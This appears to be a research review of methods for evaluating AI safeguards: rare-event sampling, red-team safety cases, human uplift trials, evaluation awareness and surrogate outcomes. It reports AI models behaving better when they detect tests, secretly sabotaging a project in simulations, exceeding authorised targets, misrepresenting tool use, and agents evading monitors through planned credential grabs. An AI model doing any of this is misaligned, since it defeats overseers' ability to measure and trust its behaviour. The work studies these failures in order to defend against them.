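Their method needs no examples of the failure, only a signal that points towards it. For an agent that gains permissions it should not have and then deletes data, they suggest steering towards any delete command. This would waste samples, because most of the resulting runs would be harmless, but a signal that is too narrow is worse because it misses some of the ways the failure can happen. They tested the method on events that were easy to verify but not necessarily harmful, so it is still unclear how well it finds the many routes to a real safety failure.

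*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), combined samples from several biased versions of a tiny story-writing model. It measured how often the stories were hard to read and how often they were very improbable, but did not study safety failures. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on the events in their own study, it found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

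An unsafe version is also a hazard. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prefer extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. The danger is small for a model that only writes text on a closed machine, but for an agent with tools, safety depends on the containment, which failed in the summer of 2026.

### Splitting a failure into likelier steps

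A chance of 1 in 100 million is the same as eight chances of 1 in 10 in a row. Splitting methods use this by measuring how close a sample has come to the failure and setting a series of levels on the way there:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

An evaluator might draw 1,000 samples, keep the 100 that came closest to failing, and copy and vary those until there are 1,000 again. Repeating this for eight rounds takes about 8,000 samples, plus the work of varying the copies. Plain sampling would need hundreds of millions of samples to see a few failures.

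Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to very small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random input, an event with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured closeness to this event by the gap between that token's score and the leading token's. Because text is hard to vary in small steps, they varied the model's internal activations instead.

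Plain sampling is impractical at these rates, so one study compared splitting with three earlier estimators instead and did not report a gain over plain sampling. Two of the earlier estimators search for inputs that trigger the event. For the rarest events, they often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The third overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased than the third estimator, but its errors varied more from token to token.

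The best method depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalized underestimates. When it penalized errors in both directions about equally, splitting was best for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, the method that estimated too high scored better. Someone auditing a catastrophic risk would probably want the second scoring rule, and so might rationally choose the less accurate estimator. Parulekar and Liu present their own method as diagnostic evidence, not certification, partly because some of the internal states it finds may not correspond to any real text.

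Weighted-ensemble sampling is related to splitting, and it works on partial answers without altering the model. Suppose that 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem to be turning harmful. The evaluator drops some of the 98 ordinary answers and copies the two suspicious ones until each group has 50. Each group keeps its total weight, so each ordinary answer now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each suspicious one has 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The model then continues all 100 answers, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer is the total weight of those that end up harmful.

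The gains so far are modest. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used the method to estimate how often TinyStories-33M writes toxic stories. The true rate for their main prompt was about 1 in 80,000. Their best set-up was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, but the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than their mean. The method did worse than plain sampling when a toxicity classifier alone decided which partial answers looked suspicious, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic.

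On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's estimates were closer to the brute-force rates than those of two rival methods, including Angell and colleagues' method. The reported rates for Llama ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so these failures were not very rare. The team ran the same test on Qwen2.5-7B.

The method's weights stay valid when someone redefines the event, because every sample comes from the original model. This is useful in safety work, where definitions of harm keep changing. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which made the event more than six times as common, and then reused the old samples. The weighted-ensemble estimates were within 15% of the new rate, while those from the two competing methods were about 60% too low.

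Plain sampling needs more samples as an event gets rarer, so a study of rarer events will tend to report a larger gain. The gains of 2, 10 to 20 and 800 times are therefore not a ranking of the methods.

### An offline effect size

Any of these methods can measure a safeguard if the evaluator runs the estimate once with it and once without it. For a filter that reads finished answers, one set of samples is enough. Let g(x) be 1 if the filter blocks answer x and 0 if it lets it through, and let w(x) be the weight:

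rate without the filter = average of h(x) × w(x)

rate with the filter = average of h(x) × (1 − g(x)) × w(x)

In the earlier example, a filter that blocks 450 of the 500 equally weighted harmful answers cuts the rate from 10 in a million to 1 in a million. Evaluators can calculate this reduction without running an unprotected deployment.

Ignoring the weights can make the filter look more effective than it is. Suppose the 450 blocked answers have a weight of 0.00001 each and the 50 that got through have a weight of 0.00011 each. The rate without the filter is still 10 in a million, but the filter now removes only 45% of it, because it catches the answers that the unsafe version tends to give and misses the ones that the real model would give. An evaluator who only counted blocked samples would report 90%.

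Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates to evaluate safeguards, though their own experiments compare models. Schwarzer and Niekum come closer to a before-and-after comparison. In their password game, users try to extract a password that a model must keep secret. A model with 4 billion parameters leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled answers before special training and in none afterwards. If the answers were independent, the training reduced the leak rate on those prompts at least a hundredfold. They tested training rather than a control measure, but the same comparison would work for a filter.

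Comparing two tail forecasts is less reliable. Suppose that a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers to every query. Every exponent in the table above then rises by 1, so the test gives 7 and 5 instead of 6 and 4. A line through those two points forecasts an elicitation probability of about 1 in 360 for the riskiest of 100,000 queries. If the original line was right, the true probability with the filter is 1 in 600. Comparing the two forecasts would therefore suggest that the filter reduces the probability sixfold, when it actually reduces it tenfold. The tail cannot be straight both with and without such a filter, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Random errors add to this problem. If two forecasts are each off by one order of magnitude, their ratio can be off by two.

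Safeguards that act in the middle of a task need separate runs. An agent blocked by a monitor may try another route, and samples from the unprotected agent don't include its response to being blocked. The offline effect is also measured per query, so evaluators still need other sources to estimate how often attempts occur and how much harm each one causes.

### Queries, judges and attackers

The forecasts, like a clean test record, depend on test queries that resemble those in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on real user prompts that carried a toxicity label, forecasting how often a reply would begin with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

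Their analysis points to two causes. The tail may bend upwards instead of staying straight, or the test set may lack a rare kind of query that is far riskier than the rest. In the password game, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a deployment of 891 prompts usually had at least one, while a test set of 44 usually had none and produced a line that described only the ordinary prompts. The forecast is worse when there is an outright mismatch between test and deployment prompts. When the test prompts all came from the mildest family, its squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would add a mismatch that no choice of queries could remove.

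One proposal is to train the model until the forecast fits. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and about 3 on the real prompts. The method needs care, because in a version without constraints on the training, the model became easier to predict by becoming worse, and its highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the topic as a whole, and an evaluator needs to test many wordings before an estimate of the tail is useful.

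The judge that decides which answers are harmful is usually a model or a keyword check, and its mistakes distort the estimate more when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in a million, plain sampling gives an estimate about 100 times too high. The error can be even larger with importance sampling. In the first example above, harmless answers have an average weight of about 2, compared with 0.00002 for harmful ones, so a single false alarm among 1,000 samples would make the estimate about 200 times too high. People should probably read every flagged answer with a large weight, which is feasible because there are few of them.

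Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to find. If the judge and the filter are similar models, they may miss the same answers. Those answers are then left out of the measured harm rates both with and without the filter, which makes the filter look more effective than it is.

The forecast also fails against adaptive attackers, because Jones and colleagues model misuse as n independent draws from a fixed pool of queries. A real attacker can repeat the best query so far, and a query that works 1 time in 60 succeeds at least once in 100 tries about 81% of the time. The attacker can also revise the query after each refusal, which changes the pool. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurement after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and refitting the line as queries arrive. This would detect a change in tactics once the new queries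 appear in the logs, but it would not predict an attack that works before the next refit.

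## Red-team tests as stand-ins for real attackers

Unlike the sampling methods, a red team tests a safeguard against attackers who learn from each refusal. This is safe because the team members stop once they have shown that an attack works. The argument for trusting the result is that if people with more skill, time and money than the real attackers can't get past a safeguard, the real attackers shouldn't be able to either.

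A red team can stand in only for less capable attackers. A few dozen contractors can stand in for an amateur working alone, but not for a state intelligence service. Even weaker attackers may succeed where the red team fails if enough of them try, as can happen with a public service. Suppose each red-team member has a 1% chance of finding a general way past a filter, and each ordinary user who tries has a 0.1% chance. A team of 50 would find nothing about 60% of the time. If 10,000 users try, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and that person can publish the method for everyone else.

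### The Institute's five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out a process for developers who need to show that their safeguards against misuse are good enough:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them, with the attackers and assumptions spelled out.
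2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as red-team results, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks appear after release.
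5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how much red-team resistance is enough. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* takes up that question and introduces an example safety case that AISI staff wrote with outside researchers.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

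*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* measures a safeguard by how much time an attacker must spend evading it. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on one route to a large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that cover this route, and red-team members try to get them answered. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the pre-mitigation model would give. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

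Members of the first red team receive a time penalty instead of a real account ban, because real bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses and would make the results noisier. A second red team sets the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks that keep banned users from returning. Experts adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the second team is not allowed to use.

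An "uplift model" then converts time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t), the time-cost curve, gives the chance of success after time t. The developer needs three versions of p(t): one with no AI assistant, one with the pre-mitigation model and one with the safeguards on. The first two come from experts and from tests of the model's dangerous abilities. The third comes from shifting the second to the right:

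p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests per day that an attacker would make to the pre-mitigation model, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. With the safeguards in place, attackers make the same progress but later, and some give up first. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

In an invented case with 20 attempts a year, an attacker using the pre-mitigation model makes two useful requests a day. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds one day per request. Each request then takes a day and a half instead of half a day, so every stage takes three times as long.

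| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with pre-mitigation model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.5% | 8% | 1% |
| 9 months | 5% | 4% | 30% | 8% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.065 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

The safeguards prevent about 85% of the successes expected with the pre-mitigation model. But even with safeguards, the assistant doubles the risk, from 0.065 a year without the assistant to 0.13 with it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold the developer has set.

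The uplift estimate also depends on inputs that no red team can measure, such as how much time attackers would be willing to spend, which comes from surveys of experts. If 10% of attackers would spend nine months and only 65% would stop after one, the uplift rises from 0.065 to 0.105 with the same red-team results. The model also uses the same number of attempts in all three scenarios, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because an assistant is available and anyone the safeguards deter from starting.

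One useful output is an estimate of how quickly a developer must react. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, a general way past the safeguards became public, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attempts are slow. A developer who could fix the problem within one month would have been in time. This reasoning fails for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which the safety case leaves as an open problem. The safety case also describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. That seems right, and the model is probably most useful for showing which guesses matter.

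### The premises

The argument holds only if the test requests resemble what real attackers would ask. The safety case relies on expert judgement to establish this, which is plausible for one narrow route to harm but much less so for a broad category such as cybercrime. For broad categories, the suggested remedy is to test tasks that are unusually easy or similar to harmless ones, because if the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with the rest.

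OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested whether such prompts could at least predict if a type of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the right direction seven times, about as well as chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it 12 times. Most of the users in those conversations were not attackers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to misuse, but it shows that a set of difficult prompts may reveal little about real rates.

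The testers also have to be skilled and motivated. Under the safety case, the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. None of them may hold shares in the company, since shareholders would profit from a release. They may attempt the requests in any order and start with the easiest, which real attackers could not always do. These rules make each tester's performance a reasonable upper bound on what a single novice could achieve. They do little to account for the large number of people who might attack the model, so the safety case keeps the red team working after release and lets it use whatever others have made public.

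A third premise is that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment. The safety case allows one exception, which deserves more scrutiny than it gets. In deployment, the developer patches newly discovered weaknesses every 24 hours. In the test, it also patches them after every three fulfilled requests, on the assumption that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. If that assumption is wrong, the test overstates how much protection the safeguards provide in deployment.

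How a tester reaches the model can change which system is being tested. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, prompts that Anthropic's safeguards flagged never reached Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, while developers who connected their own software got a refusal. Outside evaluators had to decide whether they were measuring the model or the product.

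The last premise is that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. The safety case addresses this in a few lines, partly by observing that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That observation dates from 2025 and holds up less well now than the rest of the argument.

### Results before and after mitigation

Suppose two protected models each give useful help with 2% of dangerous tasks. Without safeguards, the first would help with 4% and the second with 80%. The safeguards therefore prevent half of the first model's dangerous help and nearly all of the second's. The 2% figure doesn't show this difference, which matters if someone bypasses the safeguards, steals the model, or puts the same safeguards on a more capable successor.

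Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most developers reported results from either before or after mitigation, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused less often, but published no results with the safeguards on. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on.

Bowen and colleagues then tried the comparison on four models. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they measured ability with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger any filter. They then turned the same questions into openly dangerous requests to see how often the models complied. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered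 only 45% of the questions correctly. Neither score alone would have distinguished all three models.

Some releases in 2026 make the comparison easier. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the two as the same underlying model, with added classifiers only on Fable. An evaluator with access to both can run the same attacks on each and attribute the difference to the classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026 gave results from a new test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. These results compare two models, so measuring the effect of the production safeguards would require running GPT-5.6 Sol again with them on.

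Refusals make the "before" figure harder to measure, since a model that refuses may still have the ability. A review of the new model's system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's solution, which is to count refusals as successes. This gives a cautious upper limit on danger, but it also exaggerates the safeguards' effect when an evaluator subtracts the "after" figure from the "before" figure.

### Trials of what people can do with AI help

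The uplift model depends on how much more often a person succeeds with an AI's help, but ability scores measure what the AI knows. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that red-team reports rarely include a comparison group with only ordinary tools such as web search. Human uplift trials add this group by randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI on safe tasks that need similar skills to the dangerous ones. These trials don't require releasing an unprotected model to the public.

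*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

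Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI help either lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

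Partial progress was more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely interpretation is that AI help gave a modest benefit.

Whether this counts as evidence of safety depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers fix that size in advance, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and claim safety only if the whole plausible range of effects falls below it. Their example is a fivefold increase. For these participants and tasks, Hong and colleagues' intervals exclude an increase that large but not a doubling.

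*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the 0.05 used in most fields. This protects against false discoveries. But in a trial meant to clear a model for release, a missed effect could do far more harm than a false discovery, which would delay the release. A strict threshold also makes a dangerous model more likely to get a result of "no significant difference", so Vaccaro and colleagues' approach suits safety decisions better.

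Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, which made the tasks easier than a real attempt, but they also got less out of the models than they might have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models are now more than a year old.

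On computer-based tasks, the gain was much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them. The two studies are compatible, since answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But they suggest that part of the gap comes from users' lack of skill with the models, and that part could shrink quickly even if the models don't change.

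Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running randomized controlled trials. The interviewees could not recruit real attackers, so they used students and professionals instead. Members of a control group can also cheat by using AI, and four of the 76 in Hong and colleagues' control group admitted doing so occasionally. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its study. Another stressed that a trial that finds no benefit from AI on one route to harm does not rule out a benefit on other routes.

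### When a model recognises the test

Both red-team tests and automated tests can mislead if the model recognises them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They can measure it by asking a model to sort past conversations into tests and real use, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for signs of recognition in its internal activations.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method on 12 models and 746 records. It scored each model by the chance that the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. A 2025 study it cites reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for records of agents at work.

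The rate of remarks in a model's reasoning varies far more. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that it rose from 20% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the course of training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. The trade outlet Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast also reported that the rate rose back to 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied a different kind of task and found that the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

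These rates are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and not always put into words.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) collects several experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect. Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety test. Schoen and colleagues found that these thoughts made models less likely to act covertly. This last result makes it harder to judge whether training against covert behaviour has worked, because the training can also increase awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker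 describes some alignment training that at least doubled awareness in OpenAI's o3. Some of the apparent improvement from such training may therefore come from models recognising tests more often.

Searching for remarks about tests may also miss the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which learned about evaluations during training can behave more safely in them without making such remarks.

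Believing that nothing is real can also make a model more likely to misbehave, as happened with Anthropic's newer models in the replica of a hacking exercise. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran 20 simulations in which Gemini 3.1 Pro could sabotage a research project it objected to. In 12 runs, the model wrote that it might be in a test, and it secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those (58%). It did the same in four of the eight runs without such a remark (50%). With so few runs, the difference doesn't show whether suspecting a test affected the rate of sabotage.

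If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testing a safeguard on it mainly distorts the estimate of how dangerous the model would be without the safeguard. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests in real use but only 10% when it suspects a test, and it suspects 70% of tests. It will then comply with 19% of harmful requests in testing. If a separate filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers in either case, harmful answers will get through for 1.9% of requests in testing, compared with 4% in real use. The filter will prevent harm in 17.1% of requests in testing, compared with 36% in real use. Its relative effect, a 90% reduction, is the same in both. Relative effects are therefore safer to carry over from a test than absolute ones, provided the filter works equally well on the harmful answers that the model gives in real use but withholds when it suspects a test.

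### Tests that look like real use

One reply is to build tests that a model can't distinguish from its ordinary work. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues describe how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's last response and has the new model write another. They compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in these replays with its behaviour in real traffic and in ordinary tests, including a set that checks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

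| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The ordinary coding and mathematics tests were just as easy to spot, with at least 98.9% classified as tests. They were often recognizable by their format, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question.

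Li and colleagues point out that each family of models has a recognisable style, and that in a replay the older model's style remains in the earlier part of the conversation. Even when they replaced up to nine of the last messages, the identity of the original model still explained 8–11% of the variation in how test-like the records looked. OpenAI's awareness comparison avoided this problem because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a model awaiting release would be continuing a predecessor's. Successive models from one company probably differ little in style, but OpenAI's figures don't establish this.

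The replays predict common misbehaviour fairly well. Across several GPT-5 releases, half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate OpenAI later measured in use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model used the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

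Tests of agents need another model to imitate the files and services the agent would use, because an untested agent acting on real ones could cause the harm being tested for. Giving the imitating model access to the original files and past responses improved the imitation enough that a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time.

Replays are least useful in the cases where red teams are needed. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also tests only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how the model responds when a person reads a refusal and tries something else. Red teams can test this, but they tend to produce conversations that look like attacks. Developers can get some of the benefits of both methods by inserting attacks into a monitor's live workload, although that tests the monitor, not the model's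 own behaviour.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its activations so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. It worked, but they had created the habit themselves and understood it. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to try this method on a commercial model.

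When evaluators can't make a test convincing, they can claim less from it. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). A few months later, Apollo Research declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, citing the model's strong awareness as a reason (*Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). *The Evaluation Differential* proposes making limited claims routine, through audits whose conclusions apply only to the conditions in which the evidence holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already limits its alignment claims in this way, warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

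## Near misses and blocked attempts as substitutes for catastrophes

Many events in a live deployment fall short of a catastrophe but happen often enough to be counted. For example, a filter might block an agent's attempt to read a password file, or an attack might fail because one person becomes suspicious. Evaluators can compare how often such events happen with and without a safeguard, and treat the difference as evidence about catastrophes. Medical statisticians use the term "surrogate outcome" for a frequent, measurable event that stands in for the rare one that matters, and a red-team score is also a surrogate.

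A trial that counts near misses and blocked attempts needs far less data than one that counts catastrophes. If these events are 1,000 times as common, the trial needs only about a thousandth as many tasks to detect the same proportional fall, and the failures it counts are tolerable.

### When a surrogate is valid

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is valid if a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment (1 for patients who get it and 0 for the others), S the surrogate and T the true outcome, such as death. Prentice wrote the conditions for the death rate at each moment of a trial. For a fixed period, they amount to:

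- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). The treatment's whole effect on the true outcome passes through the surrogate, so anyone who knows S learns nothing more about the risk from knowing Z.
- P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- E[P(T | S) | Z = 1] ≠ E[P(T | S) | Z = 0]. The treatment changes the surrogate in a way that shifts the average risk, and the changes do not cancel out.

A surrogate that predicts catastrophes can still be a misleading measure of whether a safeguard prevents them. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 attempts a year to get credentials it should not have, and one attempt in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a year. A new monitor reduces the attempts by 80%, to 200. If those are as dangerous as before, the expected number of catastrophes falls to 0.02 a year. But if the agent now makes only carefully planned attempts,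 and one in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, the expected number doubles to 0.2.

A surrogate's validity also depends on the treatment. In one of Prentice's examples, blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when doctors compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the number of attempts might be a fair surrogate for harm in a test of account bans, which discourage people from trying, but it is a bad one in a test of a filter, which can prevent harm while the number of attempts stays the same.

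Evaluators also have to decide how serious an event must be to count. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths to evaluate screening. The category had to be wide enough that cancers outside it carried very little risk of death, but strict enough that a woman with a cancer inside it faced the same risk whether or not she had attended screening. For AI, near misses outside the category should almost never lead to a catastrophe, and those inside it should be equally dangerous with and without the safeguard.

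To check whether the whole effect passes through the surrogate, evaluators need data on the true outcome, which they lack when catastrophes are rare. Even a surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria shows only whether there is an effect, not its size. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe later methods that pool many trials to measure how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome, but AI developers have no such trials. A guideline for medical researchers, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. For AI safeguards, the criteria are probably most useful as a checklist of ways a surrogate can mislead.

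### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the best-known failure of a surrogate, doctors judged heart drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the beats would save lives.

The trial recruited 2,309 patients and tested whether encainide, flecainide or moricizine would suppress their extra beats. In 1,727 patients (75%), one of the drugs did, and the researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate.

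The *Preliminary report* (1989) gave results after an average of 10 months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 (3.0%) on placebo. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They should have prevented non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular rhythms, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial of moricizine continued but also ended early, partly because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

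The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected death by some other route. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found that fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-lethal rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups, so measuring a different mild outcome would not have revealed the danger. The cause of the extra deaths was still unknown. Earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had not revealed the danger either, and *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) credits the randomised comparison with placebo for exposing it.

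### Scoring near misses in nuclear power

Analysts can learn more from near misses if they estimate how close each one came to catastrophe, as well as counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts use a model of which combinations of failures would damage a plant's reactor core and how likely each failure is. They change the model to match what went wrong in the near miss, keep the usual failure probabilities for the remaining equipment, and allow for repairs by the operators. They then calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

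Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid. The core is damaged only if both backup generators fail, each with a probability of 1 in 50, and the operators then fail to restore power in time, with a probability of 1 in 10. If the failures are independent, the storm scores:

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

If one generator was already under repair, the score rises to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. Real scores vary just as much. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant in July 2024 scored 4 in a million. A loss of outside power at the Catawba plant in 1996, when a backup generator could not supply its circuit for over two hours, scored 2 in 1,000.

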